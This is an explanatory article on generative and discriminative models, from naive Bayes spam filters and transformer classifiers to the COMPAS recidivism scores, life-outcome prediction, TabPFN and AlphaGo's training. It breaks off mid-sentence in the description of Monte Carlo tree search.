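# Generative AI and narrower predictive models, and the claim that learning patterns from data leads to superintelligence

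## Learning from examples: a spam filter built two ways

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of what people now call AI is machine learning, including spam filters, the scores that judges may read before deciding on bail, programs that play Go, chatbots and image generators. Some of these systems give one kind of answer, such as a label, a forecast or a move. Generative models learn the patterns in a whole body of data well enough to produce new examples like those in it. Some researchers and company leaders argue that this way of learning, given enough data and computing power, leads to machines that far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Others think that at least one step in that argument is wrong.

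Statisticians were comparing the two kinds of model by the 1970s, decades before the language models behind today's chatbots. The difference between the two kinds can be stated exactly, and worked through by hand using just 100 emails and two words.

### Data, labels and loss

Suppose someone has sorted 100 emails into 40 spam messages and 60 ordinary ones. The emails are the data, and each one has a label, either spam or not spam. To keep the arithmetic short, the filter will use only two words.

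| | Spam (40 emails) | Ordinary mail (60 emails) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "prize" | 20 | 3 |
| Contains "meeting" | 4 | 30 |

The goal is a function that takes a new email and outputs the probability that it is spam. Such a function is called a model. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means using the sorted emails to set them.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are, called the loss. For a filter that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the true label, averaged over all the emails. For a spam message, a spam probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a much higher loss than an uncertain prediction.

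Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps thousands or millions of times. Like a hiker in fog who always steps downhill, it can end up in a hollow that isn't the lowest one.

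A neural network is a model made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative number with zero. Its output becomes an input to the next layer. The weights are the parameters, and gradient descent sets them. In a network with many layers, the units in the middle come to compute features that no programmer specified, such as edges in a photograph. Deep learning means training networks like this.

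A low loss on the 100 sorted emails is weak evidence that the filter will work on new ones. A table that stored all 100 emails with their labels would have a loss of zero but couldn't classify a new email. Engineers therefore set some labelled emails aside before training and test the model on those. If a model does well on its training data and badly on the rest, it has overfitted, meaning that its parameters reflect chance patterns in the training sample. This test is limited because the emails set aside usually come from the same inbox and the same months as the training emails, and spammers can change their vocabulary later.

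### Counting words: naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is one of the simplest ways to build a spam filter, and training it only requires counting. The fraction of emails that are spam is 0.4. The word "prize" appears in 0.5 of spam and 0.05 of ordinary mail, while "meeting" appears in 0.1 of spam and 0.5 of ordinary mail. These five fractions are the model's parameters.

Now an email arrives that contains both words. The filter multiplies the fractions to find how often such an email should turn up as spam, which is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.020, or two emails in every hundred. For ordinary mail, the figure is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.015. Since the email has already arrived, only the relative size of the two numbers matters, and the probability that it is spam is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.015) = 0.57. This way of using how common an email is among spam to work out how likely it is to be spam is called Bayes' rule,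 after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes.

The multiplication is valid only if, within the spam pile, emails with "prize" are neither more nor less likely than other emails to contain "meeting", and likewise within the ordinary pile. The method is called "naive" because it makes this assumption, which is nearly always false in real text. Suppose that every email with "prize" also contains "winner", and that no other email does. Then "winner" adds no new information. Naive Bayes still multiplies it in, which gives 0.010 for spam against 0.00075 for ordinary email, and the spam probability rises from 0.57 to 0.93 because the filter has counted the same evidence twice.

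Rare words cause another problem. If "invoice" appears in none of the 40 spam messages, its fraction is zero, so the whole product is zero for any email containing "invoice", whatever else the email contains. The usual fix is to add two imaginary emails to each pile, one with the word and one without, so that 0 in 40 becomes 1 in 42.

### Fitting the labels: logistic regression

Logarithms turn products into sums. Divide the spam figure by the ordinary figure, take the natural logarithm, and the calculation for the email with both words becomes

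ln(0.4/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.05) + ln(0.1/0.5) = −0.405 + 2.303 − 1.609 ≈ 0.29.

The share of spam sets a starting value, "prize" raises the total, and "meeting" lowers it. A total above zero means the email is more likely spam than not, and the total here, 0.29, converts back to the probability of 0.57. A missing word also counts as evidence, and once the terms for missing words are included, the filter's score for any email is −0.46, plus 2.94 if "prize" occurs, minus 2.20 if "meeting" occurs.

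Logistic regression has exactly this form. It adds one weight for each word to a starting value, and a fixed formula turns the total into a probability. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) sets out the two sums side by side, and they differ only in where the numbers come from. Naive Bayes gets them by counting words within each pile, while logistic regression searches for the weights that make the known labels most probable.

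Gradient descent begins with the starting value and both weights at zero, so every email gets a spam probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The probabilities for the 23 emails that contain "prize" add up to 11.5, but 20 of those emails are spam, so gradient descent raises the weight for "prize". For the 34 emails that contain "meeting", the probabilities add up to 17, but only 4 of the emails are spam, so it lowers that weight. The probabilities for all emails add up to 50, but only 40 emails are spam, so it lowers the starting value too. The steps continue until the three sums match the actual spam counts of 20, 4 and 40. The loss for this model has a single valley, so gradient descent cannot get stuck on the way down.

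The duplicated word "winner" doesn't distort the predictions here. It always occurs together with "prize", so only the sum of the two weights affects any prediction, and fitting brings that sum to the value "prize" would have had alone. Given enough emails, the two methods would arrive at the same weights if words were independent within each pile, and the weights differ to the extent that words are not independent.

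In standard notation, x is the input (here, which words an email contains) and y is the label. Naive Bayes models P(x,y), the probability of a given email and label occurring together, then uses Bayes' rule to compute P(y|x), the probability of the label given the email. Logistic regression models only P(y|x). Researchers call a model of P(x,y), or of P(x) alone, generative, and a model of only P(y|x) discriminative.

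### Drawing a fake email

A model of P(x,y) describes how emails come about, so a computer can use it to generate new ones. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and if the number is below 0.4, the new email will be spam. For a spam email, it then draws a second number and includes "prize" if that number is below 0.5, and draws a third and includes "meeting" if that one is below 0.1. In a hundred runs, about 40 of the fake emails will be spam, and about two of those will contain both words.

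With a vocabulary of 10,000 words instead of two, the same procedure might produce a spam message made up of "account", "the", "prize", "Tuesday", "of", "claim", "you" and "unsubscribe". The procedure draws each word with about the right frequency, but the message is nonsense because the model ignores word order and treats words as independent. Drawing "prize", for example, doesn't make "claim" more likely.

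Logistic regression cannot produce even this, because its weights hold no information about how common different emails are. The weight for "prize" could be 2.94 whether half of all emails contain the word or only one in a million does.

"Generative" thus describes what a model represents, the distribution of the data, not how capable it is. The two-word filter is a generative model in the same sense as a system that writes essays. Much of the difference between them comes from the filter's independence assumption. A language model drops that assumption and makes the probability of each word depend on the words before it.

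### Little data and much data

Modeling emails can help a spam filter that has few examples to learn from, even if its only job is to remove spam. By 2001, most researchers almost always preferred discriminative classifiers, which don't model the emails. They agreed with the statistician Vladimir Vapnik that one should "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) quoted this principle and showed that it is wrong when data are scarce.

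One half of their result favours logistic regression. Both methods produce classifiers that add up weights and compare the total with zero. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the classifier of this kind that makes the fewest errors, so naive Bayes can at best match it, and will do worse when the independence assumption distorts its weights.

The other half concerns how many training examples each method needs to get close to its final error level. Let n be the number of features, which for a spam filter is the size of the vocabulary. Logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to n, while Ng and Jordan proved that naive Bayes may need a number proportional only to log n. If the vocabulary grows from 1,000 words to a million, the number needed grows a thousandfold if it is proportional to n, but only doubles if it is proportional to log n.

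This is possible because naive Bayes estimates each fraction separately, by counting. The chance that an estimate is off by more than a given margin shrinks exponentially as the number of emails grows. With n words there are about 2n fractions, and to keep them all within the margin, the number of emails has to grow only with log n. Even a small error can change the verdict on an email whose total is close to zero, so the proof also requires that few emails have totals near zero. That condition holds, for instance, when a fixed share of the words carries real information about the label and the words are not too strongly dependent on one another.

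Together, the two halves imply that naive Bayes should do better when examples are few, and that logistic regression should catch up and probably overtake it as examples accumulate. To test this, Ng and Jordan ran both methods on 15 public datasets, eight with continuous measurements and seven with discrete features, and averaged each result over 1,000 random divisions into training and test data. Most of the results matched the prediction. In a few cases, mainly on very small datasets, logistic regression never caught up. Ng and Jordan presumed that it would have overtaken naive Bayes with more data, which is plausible but could not be tested on those datasets.

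Generative models do not always learn faster. In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with a generative method and found only a slight difference in efficiency. Ng and Jordan pointed out that Efron's generative method estimated how every pair of features varies together, which itself requires a number of examples proportional to n. Naive Bayes therefore owes its speed to its crude assumption. A model that drops the assumption may describe the data far better but no longer learn faster than logistic regression.

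The 2001 proof had two other restrictions. It covered only a choice between two labels, and it assumed that logistic regression directly minimises the number of mistakes, when in practice it minimises a smoother loss such as the logarithmic one above. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, removed both restrictions and found the same log n against n, under similar conditions on the data. They also took trained image networks, froze their parameters, and used their outputs as features for either naive Bayes or logistic regression on two standard sets of small photographs. Naive Bayes approached its final error with fewer examples than logistic regression did in every setting. The crossover appeared with networks that had been trained on labels, which suggests that how a network was trained affects which classifier suits its features.

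Terner and colleagues repeated the comparison on six of the original 15 datasets, with 200 random divisions at each training size. Their curves had the same general shapes as those of 2001. In their simulations, however, naive Bayes seemed to settle at a lower error than logistic regression when the artificial data came close to a bell curve. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because the theorem compares only classifiers from the same family. A naive Bayes program that estimates a separate spread for each class, as common software does, is not in the same family as logistic regression.

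They propose a hybrid of the two methods. For each feature, it computes the naive Bayes term, which is the logarithm of how many times more common the feature's value is in one class than in the other. Logistic regression then fits a weight to each term. Plain naive Bayes is the special case in which every weight equals one. The hybrid often made fewer errors than either naive Bayes or logistic regression alone, so a generative description of the data can be useful even when the only goal is to predict the label.

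### The same contest with transformers

Naive Bayes and logistic regression are tiny models by current standards. Today's language systems use the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. It works on tokens (pieces of text, often part of a word), and at each layer it combines information from each token with information from the others. In *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), Kasa, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon tested whether the old crossover also occurs in transformers. They used nine public datasets of short texts with labels, including news topics, film reviews and offensive posts.

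They compared five ways of training a transformer to classify:

- The encoder is the discriminative method. It takes in the whole text and outputs a probability for each label, much like logistic regression on top of features that the network has learned for itself.
- The next-token model is fully generative. It starts from a label and gives a probability to each token of the text in turn. To classify a text, it runs once per possible label, and the label under which the text comes out most probable wins. This is the naive Bayes filter without the independence assumption.
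- A variant of the next-token model has the label at the end of the text, so that a single run is enough.
- The masked model learns to fill in tokens that the training procedure has hidden, 15 per cent of them at a time, and at the end it fills in the label. It only approximates the joint distribution, and Kasa and colleagues call it "pseudo-generative".
- The diffusion model learns to restore a text from versions in which more and more tokens are missing, down to a version with none left.

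Each method ran with seven amounts of training data, from 128 texts to the full dataset, at three network sizes and from three random starting points. Across all methods and nine datasets, that makes 2,835 runs. The measure was a weighted F1 score, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the texts in each class and puts fewer other texts among them.

| Size of network | Few labelled texts | Many labelled texts |
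|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All methods close to random | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion model best | Encoder overtakes diffusion model |
| 12 layers | Next-token and diffusion models beat encoder | Masked model best |

Only the middle row matches the 2001 result. In the smallest networks there is no crossover, because the generative methods perform poorly throughout and only the encoder improves with more data. In the largest, the generative methods lead with little data, as the theory would suggest, but the masked model wins with plenty of data. The masked model learns about the text as well as the label, whereas the old consensus was that a purely discriminative method should be unbeatable with that much data.

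Kasa and colleagues explain both departures with the identity P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x). A model of the joint distribution must learn both to describe the texts and to assign the labels. A one-layer network has too little capacity for both, so learning to describe the texts leaves too little for labelling. In a network with capacity to spare, learning to describe the texts improves labelling, because it steers training towards features that carry over to new texts. They took this idea from earlier research on neural networks, and their own experiments are consistent with it but don't test it separately. If this idea is right, Vapnik's principle is good advice only for small models.

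Kasa and colleagues also tested the models on damaged text, deleting random tokens until a model's score had fallen by a tenth. At 12 layers, this took the deletion of about 54 per cent of the tokens for the diffusion model, 51 per cent for the encoder, 38 per cent for the next-token model and 34 per cent for the masked model. The most and least robust models were therefore both generative. The encoder's probabilities were also well calibrated at every amount of training data, meaning that among texts given a probability of 0.8 for some label, about 80 per cent had that label. The masked model was well calibrated only when trained on many examples. Calibration matters when another program uses the probability itself, for instance to delete mail automatically above some cutoff.

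All these networks started from random parameters and learned only from labelled texts. Kasa and colleagues chose that design to separate the effect of the method from the effect of earlier training. It also leaves out what may be the largest practical advantage of modelling P(x), which is that a generative model can learn from any number of unlabelled emails, while logistic regression can't use them at all. Labels are expensive because a person has to supply them, but unlabelled email costs almost nothing.

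### What "predictive" and "superintelligence" mean

In everyday speech, "predictive AI" means systems that score, sort or forecast, and "generative AI" means systems that write text or make pictures. These terms describe uses and do not match the mathematical distinction. The naive Bayes filter is a generative model used for prediction, and so is the next-token transformer of Kasa and colleagues when it sorts film reviews. Conversely, a language model that writes essays got its abilities from training to predict the next token. Calling it "just a predictor" describes its training accurately but does not establish what it can do.

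The word "predictive" is still useful in a narrower sense, for a model trained to predict a single chosen quantity, such as a class or a future value, from given inputs. Logistic regression on spam labels is predictive in this sense, but a model of whole emails is not, even though it also learns by predicting.

"Superintelligence" describes a level of ability, whatever the method of learning. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one far better than even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain that matters to them. Both definitions require breadth, so they exclude a perfect spam filter and a program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else. The bar in US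 government usage has been much lower since September 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order that month applied the name "Super Intelligence" to everything that federal law defines as AI, a definition broad enough to include the two-word filter.

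## A reoffending score: a model that predicts one outcome

Courts in the United States use models much like the logistic regression spam filter to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which dates from 1998 and is owned by Equivant, formerly Northpointe. By 2018 it had been used to assess more than a million people, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Judges may see its scores when they set bail or sentence defendants, and parole boards may see them when they consider early release.

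### From 137 answers to a decision

After an arrest, the defendant answers 137 questions, including whether their parents have ever been in jail or prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The resulting score is a number from 1 to 10. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* lists the official bands: 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The numbers are deciles, so a score of 8 means that someone is in the eighth tenth of a comparison group ranked from lowest to highest risk, not that they have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending.

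Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS turns answers into a score. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the method got something close to a weighted sum, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions. If they are right, COMPAS works roughly like the spam filter, but with answers instead of words.

A score leads to a decision only once someone has chosen a threshold. Suppose a court can either detain or release each defendant, and has a probability of reoffending for each. If detaining a person who would have stayed out of trouble is as bad as releasing one who reoffends, the court should detain anyone above 50 per cent. If wrongful detention is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, because at that point the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The court cannot learn how much worse wrongful detention is from data on past defendants,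 however much it has. Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, adds that using a single threshold may be wrong, because courts can also order supervised release, and because two people equally likely to reoffend may be likely to commit very different crimes.

Training adjusts every weight to fit a single label, so the model can't answer any other question, such as whether a drug programme would help this defendant or what kind of crime to expect. COMPAS has a second model, with its own score, for violent crime. Answering any further question would require new cases with known answers and another round of training.

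The court wants to know whether a person will commit another crime, but the model is trained on arrest records and predicts whether they will be arrested again. Police never catch some offenders, and they arrest some people who did nothing, so a model can predict arrests well and crime less well. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, the model will also tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending for people who live there, relative to people elsewhere.

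### COMPAS against untrained people

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than people with no training. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from the records of 7,214 in Broward County, Florida, and recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after every answer whether it was right. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority answer counted as the crowd's prediction.

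Dressel and Farid also trained a simple model on just two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions. It was right about 67 per cent of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always answering "will not reoffend" | 53% |
| One untrained person, on average | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |
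| Majority of 20 untrained people | 67.0% |
| Model with two inputs | about 67% |

The first row needs no model, because it predicts that no defendant will be arrested again. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that police arrested 47 per cent of the 1,000 defendants again within two years, so this prediction is right 53 per cent of the time. COMPAS avoids about a quarter of the mistakes that this rule makes, but a prediction based on two numbers from a court file does just as well.

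In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and found nearly the same accuracy, 64 per cent for people and 65 per cent for COMPAS. They also tested predictions of violent crime, for which police rearrested only 11 per cent of defendants. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. People were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback after each answer and 60 per cent without it, because they kept overestimating the risk. By this measure, however, COMPAS did no better than answering "no" for every defendant, which would also be right 89 per cent of the time.

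Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is so common. A fairer test is whether the model ranks people correctly by risk. Using records from a southwestern state, Lin and colleagues gave participants 15 facts about each person, including work history and drinking, but no feedback on their predictions. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison, whereas a random half would contain 50 per cent. The riskiest half contained 74 per cent when ranked by a standard checklist called the LSI-R, and 80 per cent when ranked by logistic regression.

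Bansak reanalysed the original Florida data and also found that the crowd was overconfident when nearly all 20 people agreed, whereas the probabilities from logistic regression and from a more complex model matched the actual rates of reoffending much better. Dressel and Farid disputed that feedback had made their test unrealistic, telling Scientific American that people who make these predictions in real courts have experience that online workers lack. On balance, untrained people can match a statistical model when a few facts provide most of the useful information and someone has already picked those facts out, but they do worse than the model when they have to pick the facts themselves.

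### Thousands of inputs, little improvement

COMPAS might be a badly made product, so a better test of how well life outcomes can be predicted would use richer data and let many experts compete. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran such a test in 2017, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

The data came from a study that had followed 4,242 families in large US cities since a child's birth around 2000. Interviewers had questioned mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children's vocabulary and observed their homes. By the time the children were nine, the study had collected 12,942 variables per family. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit", whether the household had been evicted or suffered material hardship, and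 whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest.

The organisers scored each entry with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of always guessing the average).

An R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 is perfect. Of the 160 teams, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is calculated from squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

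A benchmark model with four inputs came close to the winners and beat many of the other entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the outcome itself or something similar measured at age nine. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They also failed on the same families, typically those in which something unusual had happened, such as an eviction.

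*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) largely rules out the possibility that the six outcomes were an unlucky choice. The paper reports results from thousands of models trained for each of hundreds of outcomes, and their predictions were still poor.

### Where the errors come from

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

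prediction error = variation among people with identical inputs + error in estimating the average for those people.

The first part of the prediction error is irreducible error. No algorithm can lower it, because a model gives the same prediction to people with the same input data, even when their outcomes differ. The second part is learning error, which better methods or more cases can reduce.

Some irreducible error comes from events after the inputs were recorded. One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, had a stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. She later dropped out of school. A boy called Charles, a good student at an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games, before his mother moved him back upstairs. His average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the predicted average was 3.15.

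Other errors come from facts that the survey could have captured but didn't. Lola, whose mother was involved in illegal activities at the time, got to school because an elderly neighbour helped her get ready every morning. Her average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest possible answer. Her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police, but the survey had no answer that distinguished this from ordinary coolness. "Irreducible" error therefore includes both chance and missing information, and nobody can tell from the predictions alone how much of each there is.

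Adding questions would reduce the missing information but make learning harder. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would have 500,500 parameters to estimate from 2,121 training families.

Government registers can solve the shortage of cases. In a Dutch competition called PreFer, teams predicted whether a person would have a child within three years, using either registers covering about 6 million people or a detailed survey with 1,382 usable cases. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports that prediction remained difficult with both. Since the registers contain millions of cases, a shortage of cases can't be the main problem. But registers don't record whether a couple is hoping for a baby, so the result doesn't prove that the main problem is chance.

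Even a correctly learned pattern can stop holding in another place or time. The Public Safety Assessment, another US pretrial tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that violent reoffending in some places that use the tool is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Policies can also create patterns in the data. One hospital model learned that asthma patients were at lower risk of readmission, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. If a hospital used that prediction to withhold intensive care, it would remove the reason for the low risk.

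### The case against deciding by prediction

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan call a system "predictive optimisation" if it uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and someone bases a decision about that individual on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, but a program that grades essays by imitating human graders doesn't, because it predicts no future event. Wang and colleagues picked eight important systems from 387 articles and reports, including systems used in child protection, hiring and lending. They checked each system for seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight.

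Wang and colleagues' deepest objection is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. Setting bail higher because of a high predicted risk can itself make reoffending more likely. The model learned what happened under past decisions, so a judge can't use it to determine which decision would work best. Defenders of prediction compare such decisions to carrying an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues looked for problems that really resemble the umbrella and found none.

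Another objection concerns fairness between groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be misclassified by COMPAS as higher risk. Better engineering cannot remove every such gap. For example, a score might rate people only as high or low risk, with 60 per cent of those rated high and 20 per cent of those rated low reoffending in each group. If 50 of 100 people in group A are rated high, 20 of the 60 who don't reoffend are misclassified, or 33 per cent. If only 20 of 100 people in group B are rated high, 8 of the 72 who don't reoffend are misclassified, or 11 per cent. A high rating means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are three times as likely to be misclassified if they belong to group A.

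The remaining objections are more practical. Defendants can't properly contest a secret formula, even when their criminal record contains a mistake. They can also guess the favorable answer to the COMPAS question about whether they agree that some people "must be treated roughly". Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that anyone who wants to deploy one should have to show how it avoids the flaws. They are more lenient when the stakes are low, as in choosing who sees a travel advertisement.

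Defenders of such scores can reply that someone has to decide, and that judges also err. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, expensive and often biased. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that using a model in place of judges could cut pretrial detention by 40 per cent with no more crime and smaller racial disparities, a well-known result that Lundberg and colleagues cite. But the releases were simulated. Nobody could observe what the detained defendants would have done if judges had freed them, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how they would have behaved.

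The reply is strong against unaided intuition, especially given the results of Lin and colleagues, but weaker against other options. Wang and colleagues note that simple formulas a clerk can work out by hand often match machine learning, and that courts can help defendants turn up for their hearings instead of detaining those who might not. A model's prediction about an individual can also be arbitrary. In Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes equally accurate models that disagree about the same people. The same researchers also built models significantly more accurate than RisCanvi, so existing tools leave some room for improvement.

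### Do broadly pretrained models predict better?

For decades, boosted decision trees were the usual choice for data in tables. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "under 25?" and "more than three convictions?", with a prediction at the end of each path. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by those before it, and this training must be repeated for every new table.

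TabPFN, a neural network from Prior Labs, works differently. Its developers train it in advance on a huge number of artificial tables, produced by a program that invents relationships between columns. From these it learns a general procedure for learning from tables. A user then supplies a real table of labelled rows and a new row without a label. The network reads them all and outputs probabilities for the missing label, without any change to its parameters.

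The first version of TabPFN handled 1,000 rows. The second handled 10,000 and was the first model of this type to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). The current version, which Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced in September, handles a million. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, its most accurate variant wins 96 per cent of comparisons with the best model without such pretraining.

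The lead is smaller where the new cases differ from the old ones. On tests that involve a later period or an unseen group, such as a new hospital, conventional neural networks tuned for each dataset still come out ahead overall, although TabPFN-3.5 draws level on tables of up to 100,000 rows. A reoffending score faces both kinds of change. Medical data show a similar split for the previous version, as these results from *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) illustrate (higher is better, and XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees):

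| Clinical dataset | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.759 | 0.792 |

TabPFN-3's lead in the first two rows is within the reported margin of variation, but its deficit in the last two exceeds that margin.

TabPFN has features of both narrow and general models. COMPAS's weights are specific to one prediction task, whereas TabPFN gets its task from the labelled rows it is given, so one network can replace thousands of separately trained ones. It still needs those labels, though, and only predicts the missing values in one column. Broad pretraining also doesn't remove irreducible error. A better learner can get closer to the average outcome for people with Bella's record at age nine, but it can't learn from that record that her father will die.

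Language models can use information in text that tables lack. *Large language models predict cognition and education* describes models that used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict the writers' cognitive ability and educational attainment, with accuracy close to or better than that of predictions from genetic data or expert assessment. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) reports that in low-security correctional facilities, where ordinary records were of little use in predicting who would reoffend, measures that a language model extracted from residents' written exchanges helped.

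A language model's general knowledge has helped less when the model is given no new information about the people concerned. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) gave a language model the ordinary table of facts about a group of defendants, in case what it had read about reoffending would improve its predictions. The predictions explained nothing that the table didn't already explain, though this was a hard test, since even criminal history failed to predict reoffending in that group. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) describes a method used by one team in PreFer, a competition to predict births, to turn Dutch register entries into written life stories for a language model. Births remained hard to predict across the competition. So far, predictions about individual lives have improved mainly from letting models read what people wrote,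 and much less from the models' knowledge of other subjects.

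## A Go-playing program: optimising towards a stated goal

COMPAS estimates a risk and leaves the decision to a judge, whereas an optimisation program searches for the decision itself. Someone states a goal as a number to raise or lower, and the program looks for the choice that raises or lowers it most. The strongest Go programs work this way and also learn from millions of games, but optimisation doesn't require learning.

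### Planning a delivery route

Suppose a van leaves a depot, visits four customers and returns, and the firm wants the trip to be as short as possible. The objective is the total distance, and the choices are the possible orders of the visits. There may also be constraints, which any acceptable route must satisfy. For example, a bakery may need its flour before seven, or the van may hold only 20 crates.

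The van can visit four customers in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Each round trip is the same length in either direction, so the five places allow 12 distinct trips, and a computer can measure them all. Ten places allow 181,440 trips, and 20 places allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. At a billion trips per second, measuring them all would take nearly two years for 20 places and almost ten million years for 25.

A solver therefore has to skip most of the possibilities. If the best complete trip so far is 40 km long, and the first three stops of another already take 41 km, the solver can discard every trip that begins with those three stops. This pruning still finds the shortest trip and proves that it is the shortest, though it can be slow. A faster approach starts with any trip and keeps making small changes that shorten it, such as reversing a stretch where the route crosses itself. It usually finds a good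 trip, but not necessarily the shortest.

None of this uses examples of past routes. The firm may use a predictive model to estimate driving times, but the solver takes both those times and the objective as given. If the firm asks for the shortest distance, a customer with an urgent order may be visited last. More computing power will not reveal that the firm should have minimised waiting times instead.

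### AlphaGo: learning where to search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. The objective is to win, the choices are the moves, and the constraints are the rules. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that a typical game has about 150 moves, with about 250 legal options for each, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. The same calculation for chess gives about 10¹²³.

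Pruning is also harder than for the van, because a half-finished game of Go has no score to compare, while a half-finished route already has a length. Chess programs long relied on formulas, written by experts, that count pieces and check the king's safety. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found formulas that worked for Go, so programs had to learn from games.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaGo in three stages. In the first, a neural network with 13 layers learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions on an internet Go server. This is discriminative learning, as in the spam filter, but the input is a board position instead of an email and the label is the human's move. On games set aside for testing, the move the network rated most likely matched the human's 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for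 the best earlier result from another group.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. A copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made all its moves in a game more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The result of a single game is weak evidence about any one move, since the winner may have played some bad moves, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins. The resulting network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network trained only to imitate humans.

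In the third stage, another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. Training it on complete human games led to overfitting. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result, and the network memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game. After training on these, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

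AlphaGo combined its networks in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. To choose a move, it repeats these steps thousands of times:

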